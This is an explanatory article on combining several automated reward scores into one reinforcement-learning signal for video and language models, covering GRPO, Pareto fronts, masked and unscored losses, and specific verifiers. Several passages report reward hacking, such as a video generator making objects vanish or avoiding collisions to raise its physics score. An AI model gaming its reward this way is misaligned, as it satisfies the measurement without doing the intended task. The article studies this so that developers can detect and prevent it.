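# Combining many automated rewards into one training signal, and the tradeoffs this can hide

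## What a composite reward is and when a tradeoff is hidden

A composite reward is a single number that combines several automated scores of the same output. Developers of language, image and video models use it in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model produces outputs and learns to produce more like those that scored well. The usual training algorithms need one number per output, so a developer who cares about several qualities has to decide how to merge their scores. That decision also determines which quality takes priority when two conflict.

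### Sampling, scoring and updating

A generative model first learns from a very large collection of text, images or video (pretraining). This teaches it what is typical of the collection, which is often not what users want. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *Video Generation Models*, a survey of later training stages, that video models fresh from pretraining tend to reproduce the average web video, including its motion blur and static scenes.

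Reinforcement learning then proceeds in a loop. The model, called the policy, receives a prompt and generates several outputs, called rollouts. The rollouts differ because each is sampled at random from the probabilities the policy assigns to possible outputs. A program scores every rollout, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The loop then repeats with new prompts. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way for 10,400 steps, generating 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A rule checked the final result of each mathematics problem and test cases checked the code, so nobody had to grade the answers by hand.

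A verifier is a program or model that automatically scores one property of an output. It may be exact, like a unit test, or a learned estimate, like a model's judgment of whether two faces belong to the same person. The score from one verifier is a reward component, and a composite reward combines two or more components. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with an equally weighted sum of two components, one for accuracy and one for format (whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags).

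The size of the reward matters less than how it compares with the rewards of other rollouts. This comparison is the advantage, and it sets the direction and size of the update. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the same company introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the comparison group consists of all rollouts for the same prompt. For G rollouts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

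A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, write it out as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose four rollouts earn 2.1, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.5. The mean is 1.9, so the distances are 0.2, 0.2, 0 and −0.4. Their squares average 0.06, the square root of which is about 0.245, and the advantages come out at +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63. The update makes the first two rollouts likelier and the fourth one less likely, and the third gives no push either way. (Some implementations divide the sum of squares by G − 1 instead of G. The advantages are then 0.71, 0.71, 0 and −1.41, in the same order.)

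Only differences within the group count. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every distance is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. When the rewards in a group differ only a little, their standard deviation is small, so dividing by it makes the advantages larger, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

The procedure also applies to video, with one change. Most current video generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many small steps. Ma and colleagues describe each step as an action of the policy, with a reward given only for the finished output.

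### Three verifiers for one video

Suppose a video generator is prompted for a short clip of a woman pouring milk into a glass. One verifier scores physics, such as whether the milk collects in the glass or passes through the bottom. A second scores consistency between frames, such as whether the kitchen flickers or rearranges itself. A third scores identity, which is whether the woman has the same face at the end as at the start. Li and colleagues count all three among the goals of video alignment and warn that such goals can conflict. Real systems may use more. LingBot-Video, the generator in *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), learned from six reward models.

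A single judge model could instead watch the clip and give it one score for overall quality. The LingBot-Video paper argues that such scores are too coarse to effectively penalize specific failures, such as frozen motion or impossible physics.

Some evidence also suggests that judge models answer narrow questions more accurately. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on text prompts with explicit requirements that a rule-based program could check. When asked whether a whole response satisfied its prompt, the model recognized 47.7% of the responses that did. When asked about one requirement at a time, it recognized 87.3% of the requirements that the response had met. Its success at rejecting failures rose less, from 66.2% to 71.7%. Judging a whole response is harder than judging one requirement, so these figures do not prove that combining narrow scores produces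 a better overall judgment. They do support the idea that a developer can check a narrow verifier against known answers and trust it further. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) comes closer to testing the combination. On records of coding agents at work, each of three narrow criteria alone gave 75.2% to 76.4% accuracy, and using all three raised it modestly to 78.3%.

Separate scores also let developers locate a failure. In the agent tasks of *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026), every failure is labeled with the criterion that the output missed. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has destroyed a vase. If the robot learned from a single score, the only available explanation is that swerving would have lowered the expected score by, for example, 3.451. With separate objectives, its developers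 could see that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. They could then dispute that estimate or decide that a bump would have done the dog little harm.

Narrow verifiers also have drawbacks, and one is that they can measure less than their names suggest. The physics reward in *Aligning Physical Reasoning and Video Generation via Coupled Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a generated clip with what happened in a reference video, so a different but equally possible motion can score lower. Averaging the scores also gives partial credit. Dash and colleagues point out that an answer that meets two of three requirements earns two thirds of the reward, even though it fails by a strict standard. The milk video would earn the same two thirds if it had flawless physics and steady frames but showed the wrong face.

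### The Pareto front

A single score can rank any two models, but several scores often can't. Some pairs can still be ranked by dominance. Hayes and colleagues define one policy as dominating another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Suppose four versions of the video generator have the following average scores, leaving consistency aside.

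| Version | Physics | Identity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| S | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Q dominates S. None of P, Q and R dominates another, and these three make up the front. Suppose a developer starts from S and trains on the sum. Both qualities improve if training ends at Q, but identity drops from 0.6 to 0.5 if it ends at P. The sum rises from 1.2 to 1.4 in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from it whether anything was lost or whether the loss was necessary. The loss at P was unnecessary because Q was attainable.

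Choosing among P, Q and R requires a preference that is not in the scores. Somebody has to decide how much of the physics score to give up for a more stable face, and this can't always be decided before training. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and Whiteson, 2014) identifies situations in which merging the objectives into one is impossible, infeasible or undesirable. In those situations, it may be better to train a set of policies.

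### Declared, masked and unscored losses

A declared tradeoff is one that the designer knows about and accepts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which its accuracy and format rewards did not measure. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward component equal to the share of words in the target language. They found that this slightly lowered the model's performance, but they kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read, and they reported the drop in performance.

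A masked loss occurs when one scored component falls and a gain in another makes up for it in the total. The four rewards from the worked example (2.1, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.5) could have come from these clips:

| Rollout | Physics | Consistency | Identity | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.1 | +0.82 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.1 | +0.82 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0 |
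| D | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | −1.63 |

Clip A has the best physics score and the worst face score of the four, yet the update reinforces it exactly as much as clip B, which preserved the face. The verifiers detected the fault in A, but adding their scores together removed that information before the update. If the generator can produce clips like A more easily than clips like B, physics scores will rise and identity scores will fall, but the total won't show the decline.

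Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictGuide*, studied a related problem outside reinforcement learning. Their coding agent repeatedly edited a model's training code and chose which edits to keep mainly by a single task score. When the agent could also see measurements of two competing behaviors, the share of its edits that improved both rose from 7.2% to 13.1%, and the share that worsened both fell from 29.0% to 20.7%. Edits that improved both behaviors had been available, but the single score was a poor guide to finding them.

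An unscored loss is a loss in a quality that no component measures. In the milk example, that quality could be motion. A clip in which the woman barely moves breaks few physical laws, does not flicker and keeps her face intact, so all three verifiers may score it highly. Li and colleagues report that pretrained video models already tend to produce very small movements, because these carry less risk of visible errors, and LingBot-Video has a separate reward for the amount of motion. *CellRFT* (2026) measured unscored losses in a model that predicts how single cells respond to interventions. It trained separate variants on one biological metric each and then evaluated every variant on all 11. Each variant improved on its own metric. Most got worse on some metrics they were not trained on, but one improved on all 11.

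Hidden tradeoffs are either masked losses or unscored losses. A developer can find a masked loss by plotting each component separately, since the numbers already exist. An unscored loss has no such numbers, so finding one requires a held-out metric, a measurement that was not part of the reward. The reward curve alone does not reliably show either kind of loss. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When reward goes up and evaluation goes down, he advises looking first at the components and at the model's behavior.

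A tradeoff is declared only when someone has measured how much performance on other components is lost under a given weight and accepted that loss. Writing down a weight for each component is not enough, because it only records what the designer intends. Hayes and colleagues argue that doubling the reward for a power plant's output does not double the output, and that engineers who set such weights are guessing at the result.

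### The designer's choices

Training a model on several separate scores involves four choices, the first of which is the scale of each score. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to call external tools using a format score of either 0 or 1 and a correctness score between −3 and 3. If the two scores are simply added, correctness can change the total six times as much as format can. A designer may keep this difference or put the scores on a common scale, as the developers of LingBot-Video did, though normalization also changes how much effect each weight has.

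The simplest way to combine the components is a weighted sum, which multiplies each one by a fixed weight and adds the results. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on the easy one regardless of the weights.

A designer may therefore decide that some qualities should not be traded for others at a fixed rate. A gate counts one component toward the reward only when another has reached a set level. For example, a stable face might add nothing to the reward unless the physics score is at least 0.7. A constraint sets a required level for a component and enforces it during training.

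Hayes and colleagues recommend training a single policy when the user's preferences are known and unlikely to change. When preferences are unknown or may change, they recommend training a set of policies and letting the user pick one after seeing how each performs on every objective.

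## How verifiers for physics, consistency and identity are built and joined

Verifiers for video usually estimate a quality such as physics or identity from something easier to compute, for example the distance between two paths or the similarity of two faces. The weights in a composite reward apply to these estimates, so the total includes their errors.

### Physics measured against a real video

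One way to score a generated motion is to compare it with a recording of the same scene. *PhysRVG* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does this for rigid objects that collide, roll, fall or swing. The generator receives the first five frames of a real clip and continues the clip. Annotators mark the center of each relevant object in the first frame, and SAM2, a model that outlines objects in video, finds the object in both the real and the generated clip. The object's center is the average position of the outlined pixels. The verifier averages the distance between the real and generated centers over the new frames to get the trajectory offset, and the reward is the negative of this offset.

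Zhang and colleagues argue that a rigid object's starting position and velocity determine its later path under Newtonian mechanics, so a single recording can serve as the standard. Five frames show both position and velocity, but they may not show everything else that affects the path, such as the weight of a ball the object is about to hit.

With the plain offset as its reward, the generator came to favor simple straight motion and avoid complex collisions. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving in the way its developers intended. Zhang and colleagues responded by detecting collisions from sudden changes in acceleration and giving collision frames a weight of three, neighboring frames two and all other frames one. The average offset on their benchmark was 15.03 with these weights, 15.41 with equal weights and 16.17 when collision frames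 had a weight of five. The gain over equal weights is small, and the evidence that collisions look better comes mainly from example videos.

Reinforcement learning itself made a much larger difference, reducing the offset from 46.27 to 17.25. The final method reached 15.03 by also imitating the real clip whenever the average offset for a prompt was above 8. However, the reward covers only the path of the marked objects, so it did not penalize other faults. In some failed examples an object changed color after a collision, and in another a second ball appeared when the first one turned.

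CoDance, the system in *Aligning Physical Reasoning and Video Generation via Coupled Reinforcement Learning*, trains a video generator together with a model that rewrites the prompts. It uses two rewards to compare each clip with a real continuation. The physical-fidelity reward is the unweighted average of four numbers. Three measure how well the moving regions overlap with those in the real clip: whether motion occurs in the same places, whether it occurs there at the same time, and whether each region moves equally often. The fourth is one minus the average squared difference between the pixels. The trajectory reward follows a grid of points through both clips and averages three scores, for the distances between points, the moments when points come closest to each other, and the points' final displacements.

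CoDance is more likely than PhysRVG to mark down a different but plausible motion, because it starts from one still image, which does not show how fast anything is moving.

A quality can also decline even when the reward includes it. The pixel difference made up a quarter of the physical-fidelity reward, yet the matching benchmark score fell from 35.6 before reinforcement learning to 34.5 afterward. The three overlap scores rose by 12 to 16 points, so the average went up and hid this small loss. The loss is probably acceptable, since the overall rating from a judge model that was not part of the reward rose from 42.3 to 61.4.

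### Physics measured with Newton's laws

A verifier can also test a physical law directly. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, built a system called NewtonRewards for objects that fall, fly through the air or slide on a ramp. The forces on such an object are constant, so its acceleration is constant too, and its velocity changes by the same amount from each frame to the next. Nobody can read a velocity off a generated video, so the system estimates it from optical flow, which is the distance that each pixel appears to move between two frames. If φ_t is the flow at frame t, the penalty is

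R_kinematic = ‖φ_(t+1) − 2φ_t + φ_(t−1)‖²

Suppose a falling ball moves 2, 4 and 6 pixels in three successive intervals. The expression inside the bars is 6 − 8 + 2 = 0, so there is no penalty. If the ball moves 2, 4 and 9 pixels, the expression is 3 and the penalty is 9.

The formula checks only that acceleration is constant, not how large it is or which way it points. A ball that accelerates upward at a steady rate passes, and so does a ball that never moves, because 0 − 0 + 0 is also zero. When Le and colleagues trained a generator on this penalty alone, it learned to satisfy it by making the objects disappear.

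They prevent this with a second penalty, which they describe as conservation of mass. It actually measures appearance. V-JEPA 2, a model that turns video into numerical features, processes the generated clip and a physically simulated clip of the same scene, and the penalty is the squared distance between the two sets of features. An object that vanishes makes that distance larger. The total is a weighted sum of the two penalties. Le and colleagues removed each in turn and measured the change from the starting model, with positive numbers for improvements:

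| Penalties used | Position | Velocity | Acceleration | Average of five measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +12.39% | +5.87% | +8.46% | +9.75% |
| Constant acceleration only | +3.92% | +1.97% | +23.75% | +8.10% |
| Appearance only | −1.00% | −0.04% | −0.23% | +0.25% |

Adding the appearance penalty erased almost two thirds of the improvement in acceleration, but it kept the objects in the picture and made their positions more accurate. The average differs by less than two percentage points between the first two rows, although one of these models makes objects vanish. A developer who looked only at the average could have concluded that the appearance penalty was optional.

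The law also holds only for certain scenes. A bouncing ball changes velocity abruptly when it hits the floor, so a correct bounce would receive a large penalty. (Zhang and colleagues treat this abrupt change as a sign of a collision and give it extra weight.) A moving camera would also cause trouble because it shifts every pixel. NewtonRewards avoids both problems by training on simulated clips, each with a fixed camera and one simple motion.

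### Consistency between frames

A geometric verifier treats a clip as footage of a single three-dimensional scene. It estimates the depth of each point and the movement of the camera, calculates where a point from one frame should appear in another, and measures the distance between that position and the point's actual position, called the reprojection error. In the milk video, a kitchen cupboard that drifts as the camera moves would raise the error. The moving milk would raise it too, because the calculation assumes that the scene stays still, so developers have to exclude moving objects or model their motion separately. A clip in which nothing moves has almost no reprojection error.

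Human bodies need a different check because they bend and turn. One of the six reward models for LingBot-Video is a learned judge of human motion. The developers collected real and synthetic videos with scores for five kinds of fault: impossible body structure, distorted faces, deformed hands, the wrong number of limbs and semi-transparent bodies. They then trained a model to take in video and text, write out its reasoning and give a score, which they convert to a number between 0 and 1. The judge needs no reference clip and can accept any plausible movement, but it can only be as reliable as its training examples, and a generator may learn to produce faults that the judge has not learned to recognize.

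LingBot-Video also has a physics judge, which is given the caption and sampled frames. It checks whether objects move without a cause, pass through each other or disappear, and whether materials behave realistically. It also checks whether the action in the caption took place, so a clip with flawless physics can lose points on the physics reward if a robot does not finish the task in the caption.

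This overlap affects the balance of the whole reward. LingBot-Video has a separate reward for how well the video matches the text, and its visual-quality reward is sensitive to the caption too. Following the prompt contributes to three of the six scores, so it can influence the total more than the weight on the text-video reward suggests, even if every judge works as intended.

LingBot-Video supplements the judges by training the generator on pairs of real and generated clips for the same prompt, always marking the real clip as better, because a generator can learn to exploit a reward model.

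### Identity

The usual identity verifier is a face-recognition model such as ArcFace. It turns a picture of a face into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for pictures of the same person. The verifier compares the embedding of a reference photo with those of the faces in the video.

This similarity also depends on things other than identity. *Identity-GRPO* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) links it to a "copy-and-paste" effect, in which the generator reproduces the reference picture instead of showing the same person in a new situation. In the milk video, the woman might keep the angle and expression of her photo while she pours. Her face would match the photo very well, but she would not look at the glass.

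Meng and colleagues made copying less useful by showing each person from several angles. They used an image editor to create the new reference pictures, so that no single pose would stand for the identity. They also replaced the face-recognition score with a judge model that evaluates the video. To train it, they collected 5,000 pairs of videos in which people had chosen the one that better preserved the subjects' identities, and 10,000 pairs with automatic labels. They kept only the automatic labels that agreed with an earlier judge trained on the human choices, about 48% of them. Without this filtering, adding the automatic labels lowered accuracy from 0.853, the result with human labels alone, to 0.812.

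On a benchmark of human preferences, the finished judge agreed with people 89.0% of the time. ArcFace, a narrow face matcher, agreed 77.2% of the time, and Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters, agreed 65.7% of the time, so a large general-purpose model is not always the better judge.

The new judge measures more than identity, however. Annotators were instructed to consider facial consistency, visual quality and agreement with the prompt. Meng and colleagues discarded pairs that differed greatly in how well they matched the prompt, but annotators could still prefer a picture because it was sharper. The identity score therefore already mixes several qualities, in proportions that the annotators decided case by case.

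Training on this score raised it by 18.9% for one generator, VACE-1.3B, and by 6.5% for another, Phantom-1.3B. The same judge supplied both the reward and these measurements, so viewers' preferences are better evidence. Viewers preferred the trained versions for identity in 76% and 63% of comparisons. Neither the score nor the viewer comparisons covered physics or the amount of motion, so they would not have shown a decline in either.

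### The rules for joining scores

The five systems combine their scores in different ways:

| System | Rule | Support for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| PhysRVG | One trajectory score, with frames weighted 1, 2 or 3 | Comparison of four settings |
| CoDance | Two rewards, standardized separately and averaged equally | Tests of the rewards and the normalization, not of other weights |
| NewtonRewards | Weighted sum of two penalties | Tests with each penalty removed |
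| LingBot-Video | Six rewards, standardized separately, then a weighted sum | The standardization answers differences in scale and variance |
| Identity-GRPO | One learned score | Human choices between pairs of videos |

Removing a component shows whether it helps, but not how much weight it should have. The constant-acceleration penalty in NewtonRewards clearly needs the appearance penalty, but giving the appearance penalty half the weight might have kept the objects visible with less harm to acceleration. Zhang and colleagues compared several weights, but these divide one score among frames and do not set how much one quality counts relative to another.

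Combining two useful rewards can also produce a worse result than using one of them. CoDance scored 42.8 on its physics benchmark with only the physical-fidelity reward and 40.1 with only the trajectory reward. Adding the two without standardizing each separately gave 41.3. Standardizing them separately, which keeps the reward that varies more from dominating the update, raised the score to 48.3.

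### HiPhy: local and global rewards in one update

*HiPhy* (Kazimi, Borse and colleagues, 2026) combines detailed physics scores with scores for the whole video. It trains a language model to rewrite the user's prompt and leaves the video generator unchanged. If a user asks for a hammer driving a nail while a pot boils, the rewritten prompt describes the wood fibers splitting and the bubbles forming at the bottom of the pot. All improvement must come from such descriptions, so the generator's abilities limit how good the videos can get.

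HiPhy addresses two common failures. A generator may omit one of several physical processes, such as boiling, or reduce a process to a single image, such as a spray of water with no impact before it. The training data consist of about 50,000 prompts, each describing one to three processes. A language model wrote a tree of stages for each process in advance. For an apple that falls into water, the main stages are falling, splashing and submerging, and the splashing stage is divided into the impact and the rise of a crown of water.

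During training, a second model watches the generated clip and writes a tree of the stages it observes. The program pairs the stages of the two trees to maximize total similarity. Half of the similarity comes from comparing the sentences numerically, and half from a judge model that decides whether they describe the same event. A pair counts as a match if its similarity is at least 0.65. If a main stage has no match, everything under it counts as missing.

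Each process then receives three scores:

- Completeness is the share of the smallest stages in the reference tree that have a match.
- Alignment is the sum of the similarities of these matches, divided by the number of smallest stages in the reference tree.
- Order is the share of consecutive matched stages that occur in the right sequence. The program calculates it for each branching point and takes the geometric mean.

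The reward for process i is their plain average:

R_i = (completeness + alignment + order) / 3

The apple's tree has four smallest stages: falling, impact, crown and submerging. Suppose the clip shows falling, impact and submerging in the right order, with similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, but doesn't show the crown. Completeness is 3/4 = 0.75, alignment is 2.4/4 = 0.6 and order is 1, so the reward is about 0.78.

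With a plain average, a clip that shows none of the process can score slightly higher than one that shows half of it in the wrong order. By the formulas, order equals 1 whenever a branching point has no more than one matched stage, since nothing can be out of sequence. A clip that shows none of the process therefore scores (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.33. A clip that shows only the falling and the submerging, in the wrong order and with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, scores (0.5 + 0.425 + 0)/3, or about 0.31.

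The completeness score seems to limit omissions. Kazimi and colleagues trained versions that each lacked one score and examined 30 videos per version. Videos from the version trained with the full reward left out 6.1% of the processes, compared with 17.4% for the version trained without the completeness score. Without the order score, the share of stages in the right sequence fell from 86% to 61%. These results show that the three scores have different effects, but they do not test whether equal weights are best.

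The stages can also produce errors. A language model wrote the reference trees, and during training the same model both describes the clip and judges the matches, so it may not catch its own mistakes. To check the references, Kazimi and colleagues asked ten physics graduates to rate a set of trees without telling them which contained planted errors. The trees without planted errors averaged 4.12 for physical correctness, and those with them averaged 2.23.

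A process can go through all its stages in an ugly video, or in one that ignores the rest of the prompt. HiPhy therefore adds a global reward:

R_global = 0.33 × visual quality + 0.33 × physical commonsense + 0.33 × semantic alignment

The visual-quality score comes from a model of human preferences for images, averaged over sampled frames. A video judge supplies the other two scores, which rate whether the main action obeys physics and whether the events in the prompt appear. All three are first rescaled to between 0 and 1. Kazimi and colleagues searched over settings to choose the matching threshold and the equal split between sentence comparison and judge, but they report no such search for the weights of 0.33.

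For each prompt, the system generates four videos. It standardizes the global reward and the reward for each process separately across these four, with the formula that GRPO applies to a single reward. With A_global and A_i for the standardized rewards and n for the number of processes, the combined advantage of a video is

A = A_global + (1/√n) × (A_1 + … + A_n)

A last standardization over the whole training batch follows.

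The factor 1/√n stops prompts with many processes from having too much influence. Each standardized reward has a variance of 1, so the sum of the rewards for n processes has a variance of n if they are uncorrelated. Dividing the sum by √n brings its variance back to 1. The combined local rewards then vary as much as the global reward, whether the prompt contains one process or three. If the rewards tend to rise and fall together, the correction is too weak. For three processes with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the variance after scaling is 2 instead of 1.

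The scaling also makes each process count for less when a scene has more processes. If there is only one, its reward has the same multiplier as the global reward, but if there are three, each has a multiplier of 1/√3, or about 0.58. The designer has accepted this tradeoff to hold the balance between the two groups steady.

When Kazimi and colleagues removed the factor, the physics score for prompts with three processes fell from 48.0 to 37.6, and the overall score for semantic alignment fell from 58.3 to 35.0. The local rewards had outweighed the part of the global reward that ties the video to the prompt. (The full method's alignment score in the main results is 68.85, so these figures are best compared only with each other.)

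The main test of the combination uses VideoPhy2, a benchmark in which each prompt describes one physical process. A judge model that was not part of the training reward decided whether each video was physically plausible and matched its prompt. The last column gives the percentage of videos that passed both checks.

| Reward used in training | Physics | Meaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained rewriter) | 60.4 | 62.9 | 41.5 |
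| Global only | 72.7 | 75.3 | 56.3 |
| Local only, summed | 72.2 | 70.1 | 48.5 |
| Local only, standardized | 79.2 | 70.4 | 57.3 |
| Global and local together | 88.6 | 79.2 | 68.8 |

All the trained versions improved on the untrained rewriter in both physics and meaning, so the partial rewards limited the gains but did not cause losses. The global reward improved meaning more than the standardized local rewards did, but it improved physics less, since one rating for a whole clip contains little information about which stage went wrong. Their joint scores, 56.3 and 57.3, are too close to rank because each has an error of about two points.

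Simply summing the local rewards gave almost the same physics score as the global reward and a meaning score about five points lower, but its joint score was almost eight points lower. In 23.7% of its videos, the physics was plausible but the content did not match the prompt, compared with 16.4% for the global reward. Averaging the physics and meaning scores would have understated the difference between the two methods, because the average is the same whether the two successes occur in one video or in two.

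Only the full combination beat the best earlier method in the comparison, which refines each video while generating it and had a joint score of 60.1.

The roles of local and global rewards are less distinct when several processes happen at once. Kazimi and colleagues conclude that local rewards alone weaken semantic alignment, but on their benchmark of prompts with up to three processes, the standardized local rewards scored higher on semantic alignment than the global reward, 58.3 to 53.0. This is probably because such prompts consist largely of the processes themselves, so a reward that checks every process also checks most of what the user asked for.

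## What a weighted sum can and cannot select

For reward components r_1 to r_n with fixed weights w_1 to w_n, the weighted sum is

R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_n r_n

The weights set the exchange rate between components. With a weight of 2 on physics and 1 on identity, a clip can lose 0.1 in physics, gain 0.2 in identity and keep the same reward. The rate is the same whether the face is nearly perfect or barely recognizable. A large enough gain in one component can therefore make up for any loss in another, unless the scores reach the end of their range first. In GRPO, only the ratio between the weights matters, because doubling all of them also doubles the standard deviation that the algorithm divides by.

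When scores have a limited range, designers can choose weights that rule out some tradeoffs. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents, which are models that look up information before they answer. The reward is the answer's accuracy plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding information, with both scores running from 0 to 1. Progress can add at most 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. For partly correct answers, progress can still outweigh accuracy. An answer with an accuracy of 0.6 and full progress earns 0.85, while one with an accuracy of 0.8 and no progress earns 0.80. Before settling on 0.25, the developers applied several weights to 768 saved groups of five rollouts and counted how often each weight reversed the order of two answers. This check previews a weight's effect without requiring any training.

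### A balanced policy that no weights select

Consider three versions of the video generator, and assume for simplicity that every clip from a version gets exactly the scores shown.

| Policy | Physics | Identity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 |

None of the three dominates another, so all are on the Pareto front of this set. Only C is acceptable for a user who needs at least 0.5 on both qualities.

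Let w be the weight on physics and 1 − w the weight on identity. (Rescaling any two positive weights so that they add up to 1 does not change the ranking.) The rewards are

A: w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.8w

B: 0.2w + (1 − w) = 1 − 0.8w

C: 0.55w + 0.55(1 − w) = 0.55

The rewards of A and B add up to 1.2 whatever w is, so at least one of them is always 0.6 or higher. C always earns 0.55, so no weights select it. A designer who wants balance would probably try equal weights, but these rank C last, as does any w between 0.4375 and 0.5625.

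A chart with physics on one axis and identity on the other shows why. Points with the same reward lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximizing the reward means sliding this line outward to the last available point it touches. C lies behind the straight line from A to B, in a dent in the front, so the sliding line always passes C before it passes at least one of A and B. If C scored 0.65 on both qualities, it would lie beyond the line from A to B and have the highest reward for every w between 0.4375 and 0.5625.

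If a training group consists of one clip of each type and the weights are equal, the rewards are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.55, and the GRPO advantages are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. The update therefore makes the third clip less likely, although it is the only acceptable one. A reward gap of just 0.05 has this effect because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale of the gap.

### Policies that randomize

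A fourth policy uses either A or B, with equal probability, to make the clip for each prompt. Its average score is (1.0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 for both physics and identity, so it beats C on both averages. But each of its clips scores 0.2 on one of the two, so none would pass if both scores had to be at least 0.5, while all of C's would.

In *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) explained geometrically why varying the weights finds points on all parts of a Pareto front only if the front has no dents. In *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued that weighted sums have fundamental limitations in reinforcement learning too. Both points are right for a choice among fixed alternatives, such as A, B and C, or among deterministic policies, which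 always act the same way in the same situation.

When policies may randomize, the front has no dents. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the set of achievable averages is then convex, meaning that if two points are achievable, so is every point on the straight line between them. A weighted coin toss at the start can reach these points by choosing which of two policies to follow, but the proof also covers policies that randomize at every step without remembering an earlier toss. Every policy on the front of averages is therefore optimal for some choice of weights. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, reached the same result for tasks of fixed length and confirmed that weights can still miss Pareto-optimal policies when only deterministic ones are allowed.

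*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, with K objectives, a mixture of at most K deterministic policies is enough to reach the front. This holds even if the designer replaces the weighted sum with another formula, as long as improving any objective always improves the result. With two objectives, the designer therefore never needs to mix more than two deterministic policies, as in the mixture of A and B.

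Language models and video generators sample their outputs at random, so the result for randomized policies is the relevant one, although a particular neural network may not be able to represent every policy the result covers. Recent papers still repeat the older claim without its condition. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) describes weighted sums as limited to the convex regions of the front, but its experiments suggest that much of the trouble comes from training. Adding the objectives together early in the update canceled 60% to 65% of the total size of the advantages. When the researchers limited the update for each objective separately and applied the weights afterward, a single policy covered more of the front than earlier methods did. The combination is then no longer strictly linear, so this experiment does not isolate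 the effect of the front's shape.

### Ties along a flat face

Even with randomized policies, a designer cannot select every point on the front by choosing weights. At w = 0.5, policies A and B and every mixture of them earn 0.6. At w = 0.51, A earns 0.608 and B earns 0.592, so the best policy is A alone. No weights make the even mixture the only best policy. The same problem arises with the generators P, Q and R, each of which has physics and identity scores that add up to 1.4. Q ties with the other two at equal weights and scores lower than one of them at any other weights.

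Lu and colleagues point out that almost all weights lead to corners of the front, such as A and B. The weights that select a flat face are hard to find, and a tiny error in them sends the policy to a corner. Even with exactly the right weights, the algorithm could return any point on the face.

A common feature of training softens this. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, show that under such a penalty each set of weights has exactly one best policy, and that changing the weights gradually moves this policy along the whole front of the penalized objectives. If the reference model makes clips of types A and B equally often and β is the strength of the penalty, the best share of A clips is

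p_A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)/β))

With β = 0.1, this gives:

| Weight on physics | Share of A clips | Average physics | Average identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.55 | 69% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 83% | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 96% | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 99.8% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The designer can now get any mixture, but the weights poorly predict the result. Raising the weight on physics from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers average identity by 0.27, while raising it further to 0.9 lowers identity by only another 0.13. A weight of 0.6, which looks like a mild preference for physics, produces a generator that gets the face wrong in five clips out of six. Das and Dennis described this unevenness earlier for fronts without dents, and Jiang and colleagues observe that evenly spaced weights tend to produce clusters of similar policies.

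Lu and colleagues smooth the front in a similar way, by adding a bonus for random behavior. On a simulated hopping robot, a larger bonus made training faster and more stable, but final performance dropped at the largest setting.

Even with the penalty, C's share would fall from 33% to 23% at equal weights and β = 0.1 if the reference model made clips of all three types equally often. A weaker penalty would lower it further.

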